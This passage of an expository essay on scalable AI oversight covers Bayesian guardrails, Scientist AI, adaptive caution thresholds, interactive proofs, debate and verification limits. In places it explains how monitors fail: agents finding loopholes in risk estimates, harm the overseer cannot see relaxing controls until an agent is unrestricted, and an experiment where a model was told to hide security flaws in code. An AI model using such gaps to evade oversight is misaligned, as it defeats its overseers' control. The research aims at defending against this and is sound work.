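Another option is to include every theory that a computer program can express and give shorter programs more weight. The true theory then has some weight if a program can describe it. But if each extra bit halves the weight, a 100-bit theory, about as long as a dozen letters of text, starts with a weight of around $10^{-30}$. For $\delta$ at 1%, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-32}$, so almost any theory that the data haven't flatly contradicted can block an action. The bound is likely to be vacuous for the same reason as a very loose over-approximation.

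Even a complete list may contain two theories that the data can't distinguish. Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from a recording process. One theory predicts when harm happens, and a rival predicts when the process records it. While the recording process works, each observation changes both theories' weights by the same factor, so the evidence never favours the correct theory. If the process then misses a harmful event, the data fit the rival better, and the correct theory may lose most of its weight. The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the data come from the true theory.

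A partial remedy is to make $\alpha$ small enough that both theories are very likely to stay on the list until the recorder first fails. If the correct theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. In the previous section's vault example, this would protect the camera only if somebody had included a theory in which the camera can be wrong.

### A simulation with exploding slot machines

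Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn money. Each of the 1,024 possible rules is a theory. A machine's average payoff is the number of its features that earn money, and individual payoffs vary around this average. If a payoff exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes, which kills the agent and ends the game. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 rounds. The agent seeks high payoffs even though they can kill it, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

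The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 rules and updates them after every payoff. A guardrail blocks any machine whose estimated probability of exploding is above a set limit, and the game ends early if it blocks all ten. The researchers ran 10,000 games and compared several guardrails:

- The pessimistic guardrail used the bound described above. With $\alpha$ close to 0 it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1 it blocked little and the agent died often. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at the loosest limit, 10%, early deaths began to cost more than the risk earned.
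- A guardrail that used the weighted average of all theories prevented every death at strict limits but allowed many at looser ones. The pessimistic guardrail performed similarly at middling values of $\alpha$, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- A guardrail that wrongly assumed independent data was about as cautious as the pessimistic one at low $\alpha$.
- A guardrail that cheated by using the true rule allowed almost no deaths at strict limits, but many at 10%. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk add up to a 93% chance of dying.

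The researchers also let an agent choose machines at random, without blocking or deaths, and compared the pessimistic estimate with the true probability of an explosion. When $\alpha$ was large, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem requires, but it was usually too low for machines with a true probability of 0.5. The overall record was good because of less dangerous machines, which hardly needed the guardrail, so an overseer who measured only how often the bound held would have been falsely reassured.

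This result doesn't contradict the theorem. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is high enough at least $1 - 1024\alpha$ of the time, a bound that falls below zero once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. A developer who raises $\alpha$ to make the system more useful can therefore lose the guarantee long before the overall record looks bad.

The game also favoured the guardrails because the true rule was always on the list and a computer can calculate 1,024 weights exactly. For a realistic set of theories, developers would have to train a neural network to estimate the weights, and finding the theories to put on the list is much harder than estimating their weights. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. If it has, the problem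 of search returns, because only an exact bound covers all actions at once.

### Making the overseer highly capable

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this research, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an agent could defeat a less intelligent guardrail by finding such loopholes. The guardrail could instead be a large language model as capable as the agent, but then nobody could be sure that it was honest. His solution is Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains the world without goals of its own. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* proposed in 2025 that such a system could detect and stop dangerous actions by AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI.

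The Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, with some context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which averages over all the theories that might explain the training data.

Training separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website said so. Whenever the Predictor explains why someone made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask about the world directly instead of asking what a person would say about it. This is an attempt to avoid the human simulator described in the previous section.

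Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, though the Predictor is allowed to forecast those effects. If developers compared several versions of a market forecaster after release and kept the most accurate, they might favour one whose forecasts came true because they moved the market. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to train and select the Predictor using a fixed set of data.

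#### What the theorem proves

If training reached the posterior exactly, the Predictor would be honest by definition. Real training stops earlier, and one of the imperfect Predictors along the way might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. They prove that, at any point in training,

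$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were a million, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

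The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the guarantee depends almost entirely on the two factors, $R$ and $C$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny and $C$ is modest, but they don't prove either claim, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. A researcher could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. This would refute the claim that $R$ is small if the search found many, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none.

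They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. For this to happen, the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each mistake had a probability of one in 100 and the mistakes were independent, the probability of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio (2025) made a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$.

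The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, but these illustrative figures do, and they are persuasive only for that reason. If the Predictor wrongly treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, this one error could cause all 10,000 misjudgments. The probability of making them all would then be that of a single mistake, perhaps one in 100. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding would also have to be rare, because it would conflict with related statements, such as paraphrases and logical consequences, and training penalises such conflicts. That may be true of many misunderstandings, but it needs to be tested on trained networks. The same researchers also warn in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if the harmful mistakes barely affect the training loss.

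The argument for a modest $C$ is that training never rewards harmful outcomes, so it doesn't favour dangerous Predictors. Critics of similar proposals worry that a network could develop a goal-directed process anyway. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would still have to produce the same pattern of coordinated deviations from the posterior, and that training could reinforce it only through an accidental link between danger and something that training does reward. For readers who doubt this, they offer a fallback that doesn't need the limit $C$. It relies on the Predictor converging to the posterior with unlimited computing power, and it requires the guarded posterior itself to be safe over a long period, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to harm.

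#### What the argument leaves out

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, describes the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover people who misuse the Predictor, hostile queries, isolated honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor or groups of interacting Predictors.

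The theorem's most important limitation for an overseer that may have the wrong world model is that it defines danger by the posterior's forecast of harm, not by what actually happens. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. A Predictor could therefore match the posterior perfectly, count as safe and still approve a disastrous action because nothing in its training data revealed the danger.

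Bengio and colleagues require the true theory to be among the candidates, and they defend this requirement by allowing any theory that a program can express. This makes the true theory less likely to be missing, but it can still have too little influence if its weight is small. In the winter example, a perfectly trained Predictor would output the average of about 0.015, even if the theory that gives 0.6 is true. They recommend wide safety margins and refusing to answer when uncertainty is high. How well this works depends on the choice of margins, much as the earlier bound depends on the choice of $\alpha$.

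If the Predictor worked as intended, the guardrail would be about as capable as the AI system it checks, and the capability gap between them could close. The less capable human overseer would no longer have to judge each action, but would still have to specify the harm and judge the argument for trusting the Predictor. That means checking how the data separate facts from claims and deciding whether training met the theorem's requirements. One requirement is that training must treat equally likely futures alike, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to test from the Predictor's outward behaviour.

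#### Objections from hidden knowledge and hostile agents

Even a well-trained Predictor might know more than it reports. Bengio accepts this but argues that it matters less for safety than it seems. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but it won't assign high confidence to a false statement. A guardrail can handle withheld knowledge by blocking every action that the Predictor doesn't confidently rate as safe. The paper adds that the Predictor has to explain its answers through statements in ordinary language, which people can inspect, but concedes that some of the network's knowledge may never be expressed in words.

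When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the Predictor's unobserved statements drift from their ordinary meanings. He couldn't rule this out completely, and suggested testing whether the Predictor interprets statements as an ordinary language model does. The paper's argument against drift is that a distorted meaning would fit badly with translations, contradictions and measurements involving the same statement. This argument is most convincing in subjects with plenty of measurements, and weaker for intentions and values, where the data consist mainly of what people have said.

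The assurance about confident answers also holds only in the limit, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may be overconfident about some questions. The paper argues that these become rare among the questions the Predictor is asked in use, but an AI system seeking approval can search for them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that training doesn't push the agent towards actions the guardrail is uncertain about.

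Joint training might work for a developer that controls both parts. But LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for frontier AI systems, which Bengio describes as an early step that would buy time. Other companies would have trained those systems separately, by methods that may reward them for getting past a guardrail. The safety argument is therefore weakest for the first planned use. An honest, independent guardrail could still improve on present monitors, and Bengio claims only this much for the early version, whose training he expects to fall short of the theorem's conditions.

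### Adjusting caution after observed harm

An overseer with no trustworthy world model can use a record of past outcomes instead. Many statistical methods choose a safety threshold once, from held-out cases with known results, and the threshold may be wrong if later cases differ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the threshold after every action.

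In their method, an AI agent proposes several actions $a$ and gives each a usefulness score $U(a)$. One option, $a_0$, is a cautious default that the method assumes to be harmless. Several weaker overseers then score every option. The penalty $\Delta(a)$ adds up how far each overseer's score for $a$ differs from its score for the default. The method chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a),$$

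where $\lambda$ is the current level of caution. It then observes the loss $\ell$, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and updates the level of caution:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - r).$$

Here $r$ is the rate of harm the overseer will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $r$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.3, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action, which is how the method holds the rate near one in 20.

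Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ actions the average loss is at most

$$r + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting level and $\bar\lambda$ is the level at which the method always chooses the default. If $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\bar\lambda$ is 3, the limit in the example is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. It does require the overseers' scores to distinguish every other option from the default, since otherwise no amount of caution would make the method choose the default.

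The method was tested on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote three solutions to each problem, each with a different amount of effort. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing the proposed change and four random files from the project. The least thorough solution was the default.

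| Rule | Solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but this doesn't show that the weaker overseers recognised the flaws. The method corrects itself using the observed losses, so the theorem holds even for poor overseers, as long as their scores separate the other options from the default. Better overseers should make the system more useful at the same rate of harm, but here they helped only slightly. A rule that ignored the overseers, choosing the most thorough solution for one problem in 11 at random and the default for the rest, would on average let through the same 5.0% of flaws and solve 13.5% of the problems. At the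 5% target, the ten overseers added less than one percentage point to the share of problems solved.

A second test used text-based games that involve moral choices. In one game, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% without oversight, and the method reduced it to 10.9%, against a target of 10%. The overseers were again Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate calls to Sonnet judged which actions were violations, so the feedback used for the adjustment came from a judge as capable as the agent. In the software test, the researchers knew where the flaws were because they had requested them. Neither experiment shows what happens when the agent can hide harm that nobody is able to find.

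The method works well when conditions change, provided the feedback is accurate. Overman and Bayati raised the share of problems with a hidden flaw from 20% to 80% after 100 problems and lowered it again after 200. With a target of 5%, flaws got through in 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% of cases in the three periods. Another method, which adjusted the threshold for a majority vote, let through 18.2% in the middle period. Overman and Bayati's method became more cautious after each observed flaw, whereas a fixed threshold would have stayed at a level suited to the first 100 problems.

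The method controls the average rate of harm over many actions, after some of them have already done harm. Unlike the Bayesian bound, it doesn't estimate the risk of the next action. At a target of 5%, an overseer accepts about 500 harmful actions in every 10,000, so a system that caused one catastrophe in 10,000 actions would be far below the target. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The theorem also assumes a harmless default, which a power grid lacks because it can't safely shut down.

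The method needs accurate feedback, which is hard for a weaker overseer to give. Overman and Bayati show that random errors matter less over time if they average out to zero, and that delayed feedback does little damage. But the effect of systematic errors persists. For example, if the overseer notices only half of all harmful actions, the method holds the recorded rate of harm at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. If the agent learns to cause only harm that the overseer can't recognise, the overseer records every action as harmless, and the method lowers its level of caution step by step until the agent is unrestricted.

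## What a weaker verifier can and cannot check in theory

An overseer that can't recognise harm will relax its controls over a harmful system, so it matters how much a weaker party can check. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives exact answers for some kinds of question. Its starting point is that many solutions are far easier to check than to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method. But someone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up whether the two people in each of the 44,850 pairs are friends.

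The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written after AI systems had settled several famous problems within days, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson feels that a proof is not far off. Meanwhile, a more capable AI system might find a fast way to search for groups of friends, which would make solving the problem easier without making the solution harder to check.

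### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication is a rare case where checking is provably cheaper than solving. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes $n^3$ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose an untrusted system receives $A$ and $B$ and returns a table $C$, which it says is their product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check $C$ without computing the product:

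1. The verifier flips $n$ coins to make a list $r$ of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, and then $A$ by the result.
3. It multiplies $C$ by $r$ and accepts if the two answers agree.

Multiplying a table by a list takes only $n^2$ multiplications, so the whole test takes $3n^2$. If $C$ is correct, the answers always agree. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $d$ somewhere, say in row $i$ and column $j$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ equals

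$$d\,r_j + s,$$

where $s$ depends only on the other coins. This equals $s$ if $r_j$ is 0 and $s+d$ if $r_j$ is 1, and at most one of those can be zero. A wrong table therefore passes with probability at most one half. If the verifier repeats the test twenty times with fresh coins, a wrong table passes every time with probability at most $2^{-20}$, which is less than one in a million.

For tables with 10,000 rows, twenty tests take 6 billion multiplications, while the ordinary method of computing the product takes a trillion. Cleverer methods need fewer, and until recently nobody could rule out one that needed about as few as the test. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved that the number of operations in the best possible method grows roughly as $n^{9/4}$, where $n$ is the number of rows. The number for the test grows as $n^2$, so for large enough tables the test takes fewer operations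 than any possible method of multiplication.

The one-in-a-million figure applies to every wrong table, however the system chose it. A more capable system can't find a wrong answer that is more likely to pass, because the verifier flips the coins only after receiving $C$. Unlike the gaps in a fixed world model, which a planner can search for, the gaps here change with every test. The coin flips have to stay secret, because a system that knew all twenty lists in advance could easily construct a wrong table that passed every test.

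### Questioning a more powerful prover

Secret coin flips also let a verifier check claims about things it can't perceive. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls are red and green, even though they look identical to him. He holds the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he did. If the balls differ in colour, the friend is right every time, but if they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is again less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers are therefore enough to convince the colour-blind person that the colours differ.

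In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power, and a prover making a false claim has only a small probability of passing. Interactive proofs work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponential amount of time (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Another theorem shows that a prover can encode the solution to an NP problem so that a verifier learns something useful about whether the solution is correct by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

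No real prover has unlimited power, so later work deals with provers that do only a polynomial amount of computation. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the prover carries out a long computation and the verifier checks the result in time proportional to the length of the input. This lets someone with a small computer delegate work to a large, untrusted one.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues have applied interactive proofs to trained AI systems, in what they call self-proving models. For every answer it gives, the AI system also has to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Asked about 1,071 and 462, the system answers 21 and adds the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that

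$$-3 \times 1071 + 7 \times 462 = 21.$$

Any number that divides both inputs must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger.

Through training, the AI system learns to convince the verifier of correct answers on most inputs of the kind it was trained for. The verifier is mathematically guaranteed to reject wrong answers on every input and from every system, with at most a small chance of error. An ordinary system with 99% accuracy gives its user no way to tell which answers belong to the other 1%. If a self-proving system has the same success rate, the user can see the failures because the verifier rejects the wrong answers. Developers can also use the verifier's approval as a reward in training, since an AI system can't increase its reward by producing more convincing wrong answers.

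All of this requires a verifier for the task. The proof that interactive proofs cover PSPACE turns the rules of a computation into algebraic equations, which the verifier tests at random points, so the verifier needs those rules in writing. Nobody has written rules for deciding whether a clause in a contract is fair. An overseer can ask a lawyer, but can't inspect how the lawyer reached the answer. Complexity theorists call such a source an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false in general for computations that consult one.

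### Debate between two AI systems

A second AI system can make up for some of what the verifier lacks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gives the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If it ended earlier, the judge might choose Bali without remembering the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the expedited service.

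To see how far such a debate could reach, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. On its own, $H$ can decide problems in P. If an AI system supplies an answer $x$ for $H$ to check, the pair can decide problems in NP, where the question is whether any $x$ exists that $H$ accepts. Adding a critic who replies with $y$ changes the question to

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

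which asks whether Alice has an answer to the question $q$ that survives every possible objection from Bob. Each further reply adds another layer. With a polynomial number of replies and optimal play on both sides, the debate can decide any problem in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a huge computation. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. Up to this point the judge has only had to add and subtract. The judge now checks whether that number is prime, finds that Alice's claim about it is wrong, and rules against her.

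Bob can win only if he knows the right count for every range. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$-bit numbers. For 200-bit numbers this is about $10^{30}$ steps, so no real Bob could find which half contains the error and refute Alice's lie. The theorem describes what a judge could decide if both debaters played optimally, whatever computation that takes. Irving and colleagues say these arguments are only analogies.

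"AI Safety via Debate" bases its case for real debates on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and it treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it holds, the gap between the judge and the debaters matters less than the gap between the two debaters. Training a system against copies of itself keeps the debaters evenly matched, but it also gives them similar blind spots, so a flaw that neither copy can see won't come up in the debate.

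### Making honesty affordable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate so that the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation.

If an AI system drafts a long contract, a complete argument for its soundness might have 10,000 steps, each of which a lawyer could judge. Paying a lawyer to judge every step would be too expensive. In a debate, Alice writes out the whole argument and Bob works through it. If he finds a step that he thinks a lawyer would reject, he points to it, and the lawyer judges only that step. Bob has nothing to point to if Alice was honest, but if she wasn't, he can find the bad step with about as much work as redoing the argument would take.

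The theorem for the simplest case concerns a problem that a computer could solve in $T$ steps with memory $S$ while consulting human judgment. Ignoring constant factors, the honest debater needs $T \log T$ steps and the verifier needs $S \log T$. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation becomes. Under further assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgments that vary at random. They have checked the main theorem for this extension in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

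Both debaters, Alice and Bob, have to predict what people would say about each step, using what they learned in training. Only the verifier consults real people, and only during training. Once the systems are in use, people accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob misses a flaw, or doesn't report it because of how he was trained, people accept a flawed answer without warning.

The method also requires that a correct argument can be written as steps that careful people could judge, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a key limitation. A system that recognises a dangerous molecule from patterns in millions of examples may be right but have no such argument to offer. A later paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), replaces the two debaters with one prover and extends doubly-efficient proofs to computations that consult an oracle.

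### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the contract example, Bob could find the bad step by redoing the work. In other cases, he may know that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with discovering it. They found that a debater defending a wrong answer could build an argument so long and complicated that the opponent had no short rebuttal.

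For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing what divides it, and no published method can find the divisors of a well-chosen number with thousands of digits. Suppose Alice says that such a number is prime because it has no divisors in either the lower or the upper half of the possible range. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of her two claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses which half contains a divisor, and the range is halved again after each guess, his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Alice can make her argument without knowing where the divisor is either. In this case the judge could run the same test as Bob, but most disputed claims have no such test.

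The judge also can't make up for Bob's ignorance by checking a random sample of steps. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps finds it 1% of the time, and would have to check 950 to find it 95% of the time. Siding with Bob whenever he insists that there is an error somewhere wouldn't work either, because he could say the same about a sound argument and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

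In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. Bob loses if Alice has shown his estimates to be wrong.

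In the 1,000-step argument, Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't profit from challenging him. She could pick a step and say that his figure is too low, and she would be right 999 times in 1,000, but that is the rate he predicted. Treating the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

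so Alice has failed to establish her conclusion. Bob has done this without finding the flaw, using about as much computation as she did.

But Bob can give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps are true. Each estimate is then off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for Alice to prove him wrong, yet the conclusion's probability drops from 100% to 37%. The guarantee therefore needs a stability assumption. For every true claim that the debate is meant to settle, Alice must be able to find an argument whose conclusion stays about as probable when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A case that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can meet this condition, because a small doubt about each piece hardly affects the conclusion. Many mathematical proofs and safety arguments don't meet it, because they are long chains in which every step is essential. A proof checker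 can confirm every step of a formal proof, but an informal safety argument has no such checker.

### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle, usually starting from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a property and others don't, and the property depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

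Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe an AI system built to defeat a given verifier. The system contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on its own code. It then acts unsafely if the verdict is "safe" and safely if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict is wrong, so no verifier can judge every system correctly.

A verifier that is allowed to decline, like the gatekeeper described earlier, can refuse to certify this strange system. It only has to check a proof about the program somebody wants to deploy, not classify every possible program.

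Melo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They propose building AI systems from parts and operations that developers have already proved safe, so that every combination is safe too. They also show that verification becomes decidable if a system always halts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed length, so a verifier could in principle try every input. But an input of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ possible values, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

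Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter that checks each output as the system produces it. If a judging function disapproves of an output, the filter replaces it with a harmless default. For any system that halts, the combination is safe by construction, as the judging function defines safety. For example, suppose a system reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat. If its final step forces the figure to lie between 0 and 1, the result is a valid probability for every possible picture, and a verifier can confirm this from the code of that step alone. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that for more complex properties the main difficulty is defining the judging function. They also warn that running a halting system in a loop, as AI agents do, may produce one that never halts, so they recommend a fixed limit on the number of steps.

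Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects this approach. He argues that a general AI system will modify itself, and he proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next modification. A second AI system could supervise the first, but he argues that it would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor, and so on indefinitely. He concludes that only narrow systems can have lasting safety certificates.

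The theorems are mostly Rice's theorem applied to new settings, and the conclusion goes beyond what they prove. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, and that the theorem about self-modification stops applying if developers restrict which modifications are possible. For example, they could require a proof with every change, which would block some useful changes but wouldn't require an algorithm that decides every case. His definition of a narrow system is also very broad, covering any system that eventually stops changing the function it computes, so a superhuman system with frozen weights would count as narrow.

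He also proves that any verifier of the kind he defines, whose verdict depends only on behaviour within a finite window, can be fooled forever by some sequence of systems. He constructs systems that behave well on the inputs the verifier examines and badly on all the others. This is a fair warning about testing and about monitors that only watch behaviour, but the theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that reads a proof about the system's code. Such a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the cat example shows.

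The same distinction weakens his argument about endless supervision. He says a supervisor must be able to represent everything the supervised system could do, which would make it equally general. A proof checker doesn't have to represent any of that, and it never needs to modify itself, so trusting it doesn't require another supervisor of the same kind.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a broad critique of attempts to guarantee alignment, collects several examples. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. For one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, the same task can require exponential memory. Großmann notes that these results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. They give developers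 a reason to choose designs that are easier to verify and to have the AI system supply the proof.

A filter that treats the AI system as a closed box gets no such help. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no much faster filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

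### Judges that grade systems better than themselves

Without a proof or an opposing debater, an overseer can still try to measure how often an AI system is right. True labels, meaning answers known to be correct, are expensive to collect, so developers often have another AI system judge the answers. They can estimate this judge's bias by comparing its grades with a small number of true labels, and then correct for it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, this method can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

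The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's grades and the truth. If the judge's grades cost nothing, the best correction reduces the number of true labels, for the same precision, from $N$ to

$$N(1-\rho^2).$$

Take a test made up of yes-or-no questions. The judge answers each question itself and marks the AI system right when the two agree. Suppose both are 90% accurate, and that measuring the system's accuracy without a judge would take 1,000 true labels. The saving then depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

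| Share of the AI system's mistakes that the judge also makes | True labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 556 |
| 10%, as expected if mistakes are independent | 610 |
| Half | 802 |
| All | 1,000 |

If the judge makes all the same mistakes as the model it grades, it agrees with every answer and its grades contain no information. Even if the two share no mistakes, using the judge saves less than half of the labels, because it marks some correct answers as wrong. The saving approaches one half only as both get close to 100% accuracy.

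A judge is less useful the further its accuracy falls below the system's. If the AI system is 95% accurate and the judge 80%, most of their disagreements are the judge's mistakes, so using the judge reduces the number of true labels the overseer needs by at most about 16%. On the hardest tasks, the overseer may have no way to obtain the labels it still needs.

This limit doesn't apply to Freivalds's test, because the test's verdicts are almost always right even if the verifier can't multiply the tables itself. The limit applies when the judge has no better way to grade an answer than to work out its own.

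### Formal questions and questions with checkable steps

The positive results cover two kinds of question. The first kind is already stated formally, such as whether one matrix is the product of two others or whether a proof follows the rules. A verifier far weaker than the AI system can be almost certain of the answer to these. The second kind is informal, but a judge can settle it through a series of steps, each within the judge's ability. Debate can help with these questions if the debaters can find the step that matters.

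Whether the grid controller meets its specification in the world model is a formal question, and a judge can use the operator's records to settle whether inertia fell below 102 GVA·s last winter. Neither formal proof nor those records can settle whether the world model includes every way the grid can fail. A debate could still improve the model, because a debater who knew about windy nights could point to the records and win. But the judge can treat the absence of an objection as evidence that nothing is missing only if the debaters would have known about the omission and could have demonstrated it. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters who can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads because nobody ever gets to see it.

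## Experiments that vary the gap between overseer and AI system

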